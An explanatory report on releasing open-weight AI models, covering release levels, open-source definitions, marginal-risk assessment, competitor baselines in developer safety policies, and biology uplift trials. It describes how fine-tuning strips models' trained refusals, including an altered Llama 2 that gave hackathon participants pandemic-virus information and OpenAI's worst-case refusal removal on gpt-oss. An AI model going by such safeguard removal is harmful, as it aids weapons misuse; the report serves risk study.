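# Publishing the weights of powerful AI models: marginal risk, release frameworks and the NTIA inquiry

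## What does publishing a model's weights change?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its output for any input. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model through an online service. Such a model is called a closed model. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it and alter it. This is usually called an open-weight model.

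People have argued about publishing model weights since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published that report in July 2024 and based it on marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing weights adds beyond what people could already do. Estimating marginal risk requires knowing what a developer hands over along with the weights and what it gives up by publishing them.

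### How a model gets its weights

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. The network's abilities lie in the values of its weights, not in explicit rules about subjects such as grammar or chemistry. Amazon's Ergo model, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters (the weights and a few other learned numbers), according to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026). At two bytes each, they would fill about 2.2 terabytes, which is far too much for a laptop's memory but fits on an ordinary external drive.

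The values start out random. In pre-training, the longest and costliest stage, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or sound; a language model's task is to predict the next piece of text. A program measures the error of each prediction, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

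new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

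Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of using it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and can use the same update rule. A developer might fine-tune a model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans, or use people's ratings of its answers to make it more helpful and to make it refuse requests for help with a crime. These refusals are a safeguard stored in the weights. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what pre-training costs, and anyone with the weights, new examples and some computing power can do it.

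### Using a service and holding a copy

A person who types a question into ChatGPT has no access to the model's weights. The question goes to a server, where a filter may check it before the model computes an answer. Another filter may check the answer, and the user receives only text. Programmers can use the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Either way, the provider can keep a log, limit the number of requests, close an account, or quickly replace the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model (GPT-5, for example) from the system around it (ChatGPT, with its interface, web access and content processing).

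Someone who downloads a model's weights runs them on their own computer or a rented one, without sending requests to the developer. Much of a developer's control over a closed model comes from the system around it, including filters and logs. Publishing the weights does not release that system, so a downloaded copy has filters and logs only if the user installs them.

### From fully closed to fully open

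Several other arrangements lie between these two. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
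| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests by software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Staged release fits awkwardly in this list, since it is a route from one level to another. GPT-2 ended up downloadable. The Chinese company Z.ai took a similar route in 2026 with its model GLM-5.3, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe: vetted security partners tested it under controlled conditions, then came wider access and an API, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. (Z.ai co-wrote that framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety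 organisation.)

The levels are also not evenly spaced. A developer can tighten the terms of an API or shut it down, but it has no such control over weights it has released, even if it gave them only to selected people. Solaiman calls such gating unreliable for downloads, because recipients can pass the files on. Meta meant its first LLaMA model for approved researchers, but it leaked onto the internet in March 2023. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked before their planned release, 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, had opened a hosted version.

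### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". In software, where the term originated, it means that people may use, study, modify and share a program and can get the source code needed to do so. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, applies these four freedoms to AI in its Open Source AI Definition. To comply, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. An open-weights release includes only the parameters, so the holder can run and alter the model but cannot retrace how the developer made it.

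Most well-known open-weight models fail this standard. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, list Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as models that do not comply. Their examples of open source AI include Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open Language Models* that Nvidia's Nemotron models fall somewhere between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the training data.

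The definition does not always require developers to release the training data itself, and some critics think this defeats its purpose. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, argues that training data is to a neural network what source code is to a program, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Initiative answers that a stricter rule would shut open source out of fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing the data. The dispute matters much more for outside checking than for misuse. Without the data, outsiders cannot tell, for instance, whether a model scored well on a test because the questions were in its training set. But anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without the data.

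Published models also differ in their licences. Lambert notes that DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model almost without condition, while Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to its Kimi K3, and Meta forbids certain uses of Llama. Courts have tested few of these terms. They may well restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but criminals can ignore them.

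At the end of 2026, Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, mainly Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and Amazon's Ergo first among the American ones, and puts both some months behind the best closed models. Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral also publish weights for some of their models.

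### Five properties of open-weight models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models, whatever their licence, from closed ones: broader access, greater customizability, local use, no way to withdraw access, and weak monitoring.

Publishing a model's weights lets auditors, academics and journalists examine it without asking its developer. Some research depends on this access. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed a model without the safety filters that most closed services apply. But Tse and colleagues observe that a release reaches casual users and well-funded attackers alike, and that the developer cannot choose who gets access. Hardware is a partial barrier. Few people own machines that can run a trillion-parameter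 model, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from groups with money and skill. Such a group can also remove the safeguards and post the altered version for others to use.

Open weights are easy to customize. Besides fine-tuning a model, users can store its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine (quantization), delete some of them (pruning), or merge several models into one. Speakers of a small language that the developer may not serve well can fine-tune the model themselves, as a team in Taiwan did to suit their own language and culture. People customize open models on a large scale. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were based on Chinese models, according to a Stanford analysis covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI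 development during 2025*. Fine-tuning also creates a risk, because training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's trained refusals. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning through an API, which exposes those models to the same risk, but the developer sets the terms and can cut a customer off.

Local use lets a hospital or bank run the model on its own premises without sending patient or customer data to an outside company. Amazon (2026) wrote when it released Ergo that customers had asked to run models on their own hardware or adapt them with their own data. A small model is enough for some of them. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* reports on several, released in November 2026, that run on a laptop or a single chip. The drawback is that local use removes every protection on the provider's side. An online service can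 screen requests and attach a hidden mark to the pictures or text it produces, so that others can recognise them as machine-made. A local user can skip these steps, as a forger would want to.

A developer also cannot take back a model after publishing its weights. The NTIA illustrates this with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that Mistral released through BitTorrent in December 2023. BitTorrent is a peer-to-peer system that splits a file into pieces, and each person who downloads some pieces also sends them to others. Once enough people have the whole file, it will keep spreading even if the original source goes offline. If Mistral had discovered a dangerous ability in Mixtral a week later, it could have deleted its announcement, published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have recalled the copies or stopped their owners from sharing them. With a more conventional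 release on Hugging Face, the site can remove the page, but people who already have the files can still pass them on by other means.

Even after their weights are published, very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, and the NTIA suggests that legal tools such as takedown requests have more effect on these than on small models, which anyone can run at home. Such tools can restrain use, but they do not remove existing copies, and their reach ends at national borders, which the files can cross. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but it cannot reverse publication.

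The permanence of published weights can also help scientists repeat experiments. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and an experiment built on one may then be impossible to repeat, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. However, a developer who finds a flaw can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, while a fix for an open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it.

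Weak monitoring is the hardest property of open-weight models to defend. Kapoor and colleagues attribute every benefit they list to access, customizability or local use. The best argument for weak monitoring is probably privacy, because the developer sees no prompts and so cannot store them, share them or train on them. But the developer also loses the usage records that closed developers rely on to improve their products. It cannot notice that one customer has spent a month asking about the same pathogen, or trace a harmful output to the person who requested it.

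How much a developer can learn about the use of its published model depends on where the model runs. Companies that specialise in hosting open-weight models know which models they serve, so a developer could arrange some checks with them. A general cloud provider rents out computers and may not know what its customers run on them. If the model runs on a private machine, only the machine's owner can see how it is used.

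## What is marginal risk, and is it the right test?

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the harm to expect if the developer publishes them, minus the harm to expect if it does not:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, criminals e-mail forged payment requests to 200 companies a year, 5 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is 200 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. A developer then publishes a language model that writes convincing business e-mails. Fraud becomes easier to try and slightly more likely to work, so criminals make 240 attempts a year and 6 percent succeed. The expected loss rises to $14.4 million a year. The marginal risk of the release is the $4.4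 million increase, because the other $10 million would have been expected without it.

Defenders can also use the model. If e-mail providers build better filters with it and the success rate falls to 4 percent, the loss with the release is only $9.6 million. The marginal risk is then minus $0.4 million, so the release has made companies slightly safer.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks.

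The main argument for the test is that withholding a model cannot prevent harm that people would cause without it. A practical argument is that people can often tell which of two situations is more dangerous, whereas nobody can reliably estimate the total danger from a model, since catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. For this reason, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach sensible in general, though it criticises one use of it at length. It notes that European transport regulators have a similar principle, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing ones. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for organisations that want to replace an established process with AI. They can compare the two even if they cannot learn the true error rate of either.

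### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, whose five properties of open-weight models appear above, adapted a method for estimating marginal risk from threat modelling in computer security. Kapoor and colleagues ask an assessor to take one kind of misuse at a time and work through six steps. Applied to e-mail fraud, they look like this:

1. Identify the threat. Who would commit the fraud, how, and with what resources? A lone criminal and a state agency would use the same model differently.
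2. Establish the existing risk. How much of this fraud happens without open-weight models, and how much damage does it do?
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A model may only duplicate what criminals already have, or write messages that existing filters catch as easily as human ones. It may also let them do something new, or do so much of it that the defences fail.
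5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can improve their tools, sometimes with the help of open-weight models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

In terms of the formula, steps 2 and 3 describe the world without the release, and steps 4 and 5 describe what changes with it. All of these depend on step 1, since a model that adds nothing for an expert may add a lot for a beginner. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that assessments of frontier models routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. It proposes that developers specify six things about an attacker before they test: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

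### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it addressed each step fully, partly or not at all.

| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of added risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised e-mail fraud | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
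| Cyberattacks (malware) | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Intimate images made without consent | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

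Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four offered no evidence that open-weight models added to the risk. The disinformation study, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it did not examine the cost of spreading propaganda, which includes running fake accounts and avoiding moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think that spreading it probably costs more than writing it. The study of e-mail fraud did not examine whether machine-written messages would get past the protections in e-mail services and operating systems.

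The one study that completed all six steps, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff in 2023, covered child sexual abuse material. They found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of such material on the forums they analysed. They traced most of the computer-generated images to versions of Stable Diffusion, explained how users had disabled its watermark, and examined the likely burden on police and moderators. Their study shows that the six steps are feasible, at least for a harm that leaves visible traces.

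The review has limits. Kapoor and colleagues chose which studies to score and did not require them to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology, so some studies lost marks on a question they were not designed to answer. The study on voice cloning dates from 2019. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, although the two lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford. Kapoor and colleagues published a reason for every mark, so readers can check the scoring. They also said that a missing step does not make a study wrong, but means the study cannot show by itself that open-weight models increase the risk.

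### Two cases with opposite results

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves, and reached opposite conclusions.

One was the automated search for security flaws in software. Attackers had long used automated tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and they protect important systems in several layers so that one flaw is not enough to break in. According to the paper, there was no known evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models for this purpose. A closed model would not have been much of an obstacle either, because the provider cannot easily tell whether a request to find flaws in a piece of code comes from its owner. In a test described in the paper, ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 were given the same faulty code,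 and both found the flaw. The paper concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The other case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had previously made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared such a version, people without technical skill could use it. The models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, where no provider could block a request. Investigators had already documented real victims. The paper judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences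 weak. It found no feasible way to stop the general models from spreading, and considered action against the specialised versions and the platforms that distribute the images more promising.

This contrast is a good argument for the method. Both cases involve published weights that nobody can recall, so a verdict on open-weight models in general would have been wrong about one of them. Even within cybersecurity, Kapoor and colleagues treat malware writing as a separate threat that needs its own analysis.

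They do not offer the six steps as a complete guide to releasing models. The steps include no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing a model or the drawbacks of withholding it, and they cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. Marginal risk is an awkward fit for those scenarios. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out, a baseline for fraud can be estimated from its history, but loss of control over an AI system has no equivalent without the AI.

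### The choice of baseline

The fraud example assumed that criminals could already use closed models when the developer published its own. Other baselines, again with invented numbers, give very different results for the same release:

| The world without the release | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models at all | $6 million | $14.4 million | $8.4 million |
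| Closed models only | $10 million | $14.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Closed models and a rival's similar open-weight model | $14 million | $14.4 million | $0.4 million |

A developer that wants to publish can pick the last row, and an opponent of publication can pick the first. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether to compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Williams and colleagues list other possible baselines, such as a person working unaided or the company's own previous model.

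The right baseline probably depends on the decision being made. A developer deciding on one release should compare it with everything that would exist anyway, including a rival's model. A government deciding whether to allow open-weight models of this ability at all needs the second row, because its rule would cover the rival too. The first row measures what AI as a whole has added to fraud, so it attributes to this one release $4 million of losses that closed models had already caused. A developer would be misusing the $0.4 million figure if it offered it as proof that open-weight models are harmless, because that figure's baseline already includes the rival's model.

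Marginal risk is hard to judge even for an honest developer, because "everything that would exist anyway" includes models that rivals have not published yet. If a rival will publish a similar model in three months, an earlier release mostly brings the harm forward by three months. But the developer has to guess what its rivals will do, it has an interest in the answer, and outsiders can hardly check the guess. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether companies should count expected models at all, and warns that if they do, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

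### How small increases add up

A release can pass the test easily and still be part of a dangerous series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable. Suppose that ten releases each raise a risk by 5 percent over its level just before:

1.05 × 1.05 × … × 1.05 (ten times) = 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

If ten successive releases each raised annual fraud losses by 5 percent, losses would rise by 63 percent in total, from $10 million to $16.3 million. After fifteen such releases, they would be more than double the original amount. A rule that forbids any release from adding more than 10 percent would stop none of them, because each release is compared with the level of losses after the previous one.

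*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with other available models as one piece of evidence, but it singles out open-weight models for a warning, calling it a "slippery slope" to justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts such comparisons with the practice in older safety-critical industries, which mostly use set criteria and a stable baseline to judge the risk that remains after precautions.

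Defenders of marginal risk can answer that the subtraction is sound and the problem is the moving baseline. An assessor can measure every release against a fixed date as well as against the present. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does something like this in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline shows the running total, but it gives no way to decide who must stop when the total gets too high, since no single developer caused the 63 percent. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford University, argues for shared risk tiers partly because society bears the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion concerns each company's own procedures.

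The 63 percent figure is also arithmetic, not a forecast. If the ten models are similar enough to substitute for one another, the later ones add almost no risk, and defences may improve between releases. But attackers can combine models with different strengths, so a new model may add more risk than it would alone. Nobody has measured which effect dominates.

### Rivals as the baseline

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen developers with published safety policies in October 2025 referred in those policies, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

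| Developer | Date of policy | Role of other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | May lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards after a rival's release, under three conditions |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust its security if similar public models have weaker security |
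| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Counts the improvement over available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Counts the improvement over public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause. It lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. *Evaluating AI Providers'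 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly objects that Microsoft's wording makes the company's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

Most of these clauses concern safeguards on closed models, but open-weight releases could easily trigger them. A capable open-weight model will usually have weaker safeguards than a closed rival because it lacks a host's filters and logs. One such release could give several closed developers grounds to relax their own safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards to restore the old baseline. The marginal risk of that release should include any harm that results, which its developer will miss if it counts only misuse of its own model.

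Williams and colleagues name three conditions for misuse to stay at the same level when a company relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's. Attackers must know that the rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, an attacker may lack the hardware or skill to run a large open-weight model and may already have an account with the closed service. Accidents differ from misuse because a company that drops its precautions exposes its own users, whatever its rival did. If its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, those users are at risk too.

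The deeper problem is circular reasoning. Suppose that in the fraud example, two developers each hold a similar unpublished model. The first to publish raises annual losses from $10 million to $14 million, and the second raises them to $14.4 million. If each expects the other to publish, each counts only $0.4 million against its own release. Both then publish, adding $4.4 million in annual losses, and neither takes responsibility for the total.

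*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, rejects the concept for similar reasons. It argues that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks, and that marginal reasoning makes failing to do so look normal. It adds that there are only three to ten leading developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be no less than a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter disputed this with a case of three developers who each have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If those chances are independent, the total probability is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Without one of the developers it is 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent, so that developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points. With a 1 percent chance each, the marginal risk is almost exactly a third of the total, which fits the post's claim. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but it hardly helps the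 concept, because it means that a reckless developer looks better the more reckless its rivals are.

The best reply is that one developer's refusal may achieve nothing, because keeping its own model closed cannot undo the harm once a rival's weights are public. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. Its policy used to commit the company to reducing its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever others did. Since version 3, of February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers do the same. It reasons that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, though it added in July that this situation had not yet arisen. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post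 by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so the change was smaller than it may look.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company will not keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That concern seems justified, since each such change gives the next company a weaker standard to cite. A marginal risk assessment can show a company only what its own choice adds, so companies need an agreement or a regulator to get out of a situation in which their combined choices are bad.

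### Missing evidence

When researchers find no evidence that a model adds risk, readers may conclude either that the model is safe or that nobody knows. The review of seven studies can be read either way. Kapoor and colleagues said the evidence was insufficient, but in their own case study on software flaws they concluded that the marginal risk was low, partly because they knew of no successful criminal use. That is weak evidence for open-weight models, because people could misuse them on private machines for a long time before anyone connected the misuse with the model.

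More testing helps only up to a point. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That August, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still said it was unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

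The opposite rule, that an unproven model counts as dangerous, would block every release and lose every benefit, including those of harmless models, because nobody can prove that a model adds no risk. A better reply to the objection is to assign probabilities to the possible values of the marginal risk, so that a lack of evidence is not automatically counted as zero risk. Suppose an assessor thinks it 90 percent likely that a release adds nothing to annual fraud losses and 10 percent likely that it adds $44 million. The most likely marginal risk is zero, but the expected marginal risk is 0.1 × $44 million, or $4.4 million, the same as in the original example.

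Because publication is permanent, waiting makes sense when a useful test is nearly finished and the possible harm is severe, but it makes less sense to wait indefinitely for evidence that nobody is collecting. Tse and colleagues build some of this caution into their framework by calling for lower warning levels in pre-release tests for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### Old findings and new models

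Findings about marginal risk also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues published theirs in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model. They estimated that the marginal risk from using open models to find software flaws was low, but they assumed that better models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing. The 2024 estimate may have been right about Llama 2, but we can infer very little from it about an open-weight model with abilities like these.

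Assessors are meant to repeat the six steps as models improve, but reassessment is less useful when nobody can reverse the release. A released model can become more dangerous after its assessment, as people find better ways to fine-tune it or connect it to other tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single test of a frontier model as a lower limit on what the model can do. A model's marginal risk can also fall over time, because an old model adds almost nothing once much stronger ones are available to everyone. Few people would now worry about the weights of GPT-2, for example.

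Developers of open-weight models have one advantage in anticipating risk, because closed models usually reach a given level of ability first. AISI describes the interval as preparation time for defenders. Open-weight developers can also use it to study what attackers and defenders do with today's closed models, and draw on that evidence to assess the model they plan to publish some months later.

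## Do open-weight models make biological and chemical attacks easier?

Gopal and colleagues ran the biological weapons study in Kapoor and colleagues' review in 2023. Participants at a hackathon asked two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 how to obtain and release a virus that had once caused a pandemic. Meta's own version mostly refused. Someone had altered the other version so that it no longer refused, and Gopal and colleagues reported that it gave some participants nearly all the key information.

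The exercise cannot show marginal risk because nobody tried the task with web search alone. Suppose eight of ten people using the altered model find the information. The model has added nothing if eight of ten people with a search engine would find it too, but it has made a large difference if only one would. Researchers call this improvement in people's performance uplift.

Sceptics argued that a chatbot could only repeat what a search engine already finds. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, replies that there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting a complete answer, and searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. A trial can test this by comparing people who use a chatbot with people who have only a search engine.

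### The first trials with a comparison group

In 2024 the research institute RAND published a trial by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack, some with the internet only and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 teams took part and that the plans made with a model were not significantly more workable (p = 0.64). If the model had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time. The trial's main weakness is its small number of teams, which meant it could have revealed only a very large effect. The models also dated from the summer of 2023.

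OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 in the same period, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The participants also only wrote answers and did no laboratory work.

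GPT-4 is a closed model, and Gupta and colleagues say RAND's trial also used it. These trials therefore measured what AI adds to web search, not what publishing a model's weights adds when closed models, and perhaps other open-weight ones, are already available.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they removed the model's refusals and then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They never released these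 copies.

They compared the results with those of a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, and with those of the unaltered open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level it calls High, at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
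|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about creating threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

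The altered model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, by a small margin, but it did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. Zhang points out that on tacit knowledge, the best models of both kinds came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for experts. The model OpenAI planned to publish had less of a lead, because another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most tests.

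In cybersecurity, the extra training helped very little. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered copy did slightly better than the ordinary model, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. In simulated computer networks, which require a long series of steps, none of the models succeeded without hints.

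According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues raise most of the objections to their study themselves. They did not give competing open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their training sets were small and their tools simple, so an attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than their "worst case" suggests. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

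The comparison with o3 may also underestimate what publication adds, because it may set the closed baseline too high. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, which was not available to the public, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the closed model. Real attackers may get less. The comparison with other open-weight models avoids this problem, which makes it the better evidence for OpenAI's decision. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps, each minor compared with the previous release, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any clear jump. They expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

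### What open-weight models know in 2026

Open-weight models now answer difficult biology questions much better than human experts do. The American company Reflection AI tested 13 of them, including gpt-oss-120b and its own new model Beam, and published the scores in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Four of the tests come from SecureBio:

| Test | Experts' score | Best open-weight model | Beam |
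|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (questions without images) | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 52% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61% | 61% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 37.9% |

Three of these tests are stricter than ordinary multiple choice. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong one. A random guess would be right about one time in sixteen with four statements and far less often with ten. On the pathogen test, the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3 percent, well above the experts.

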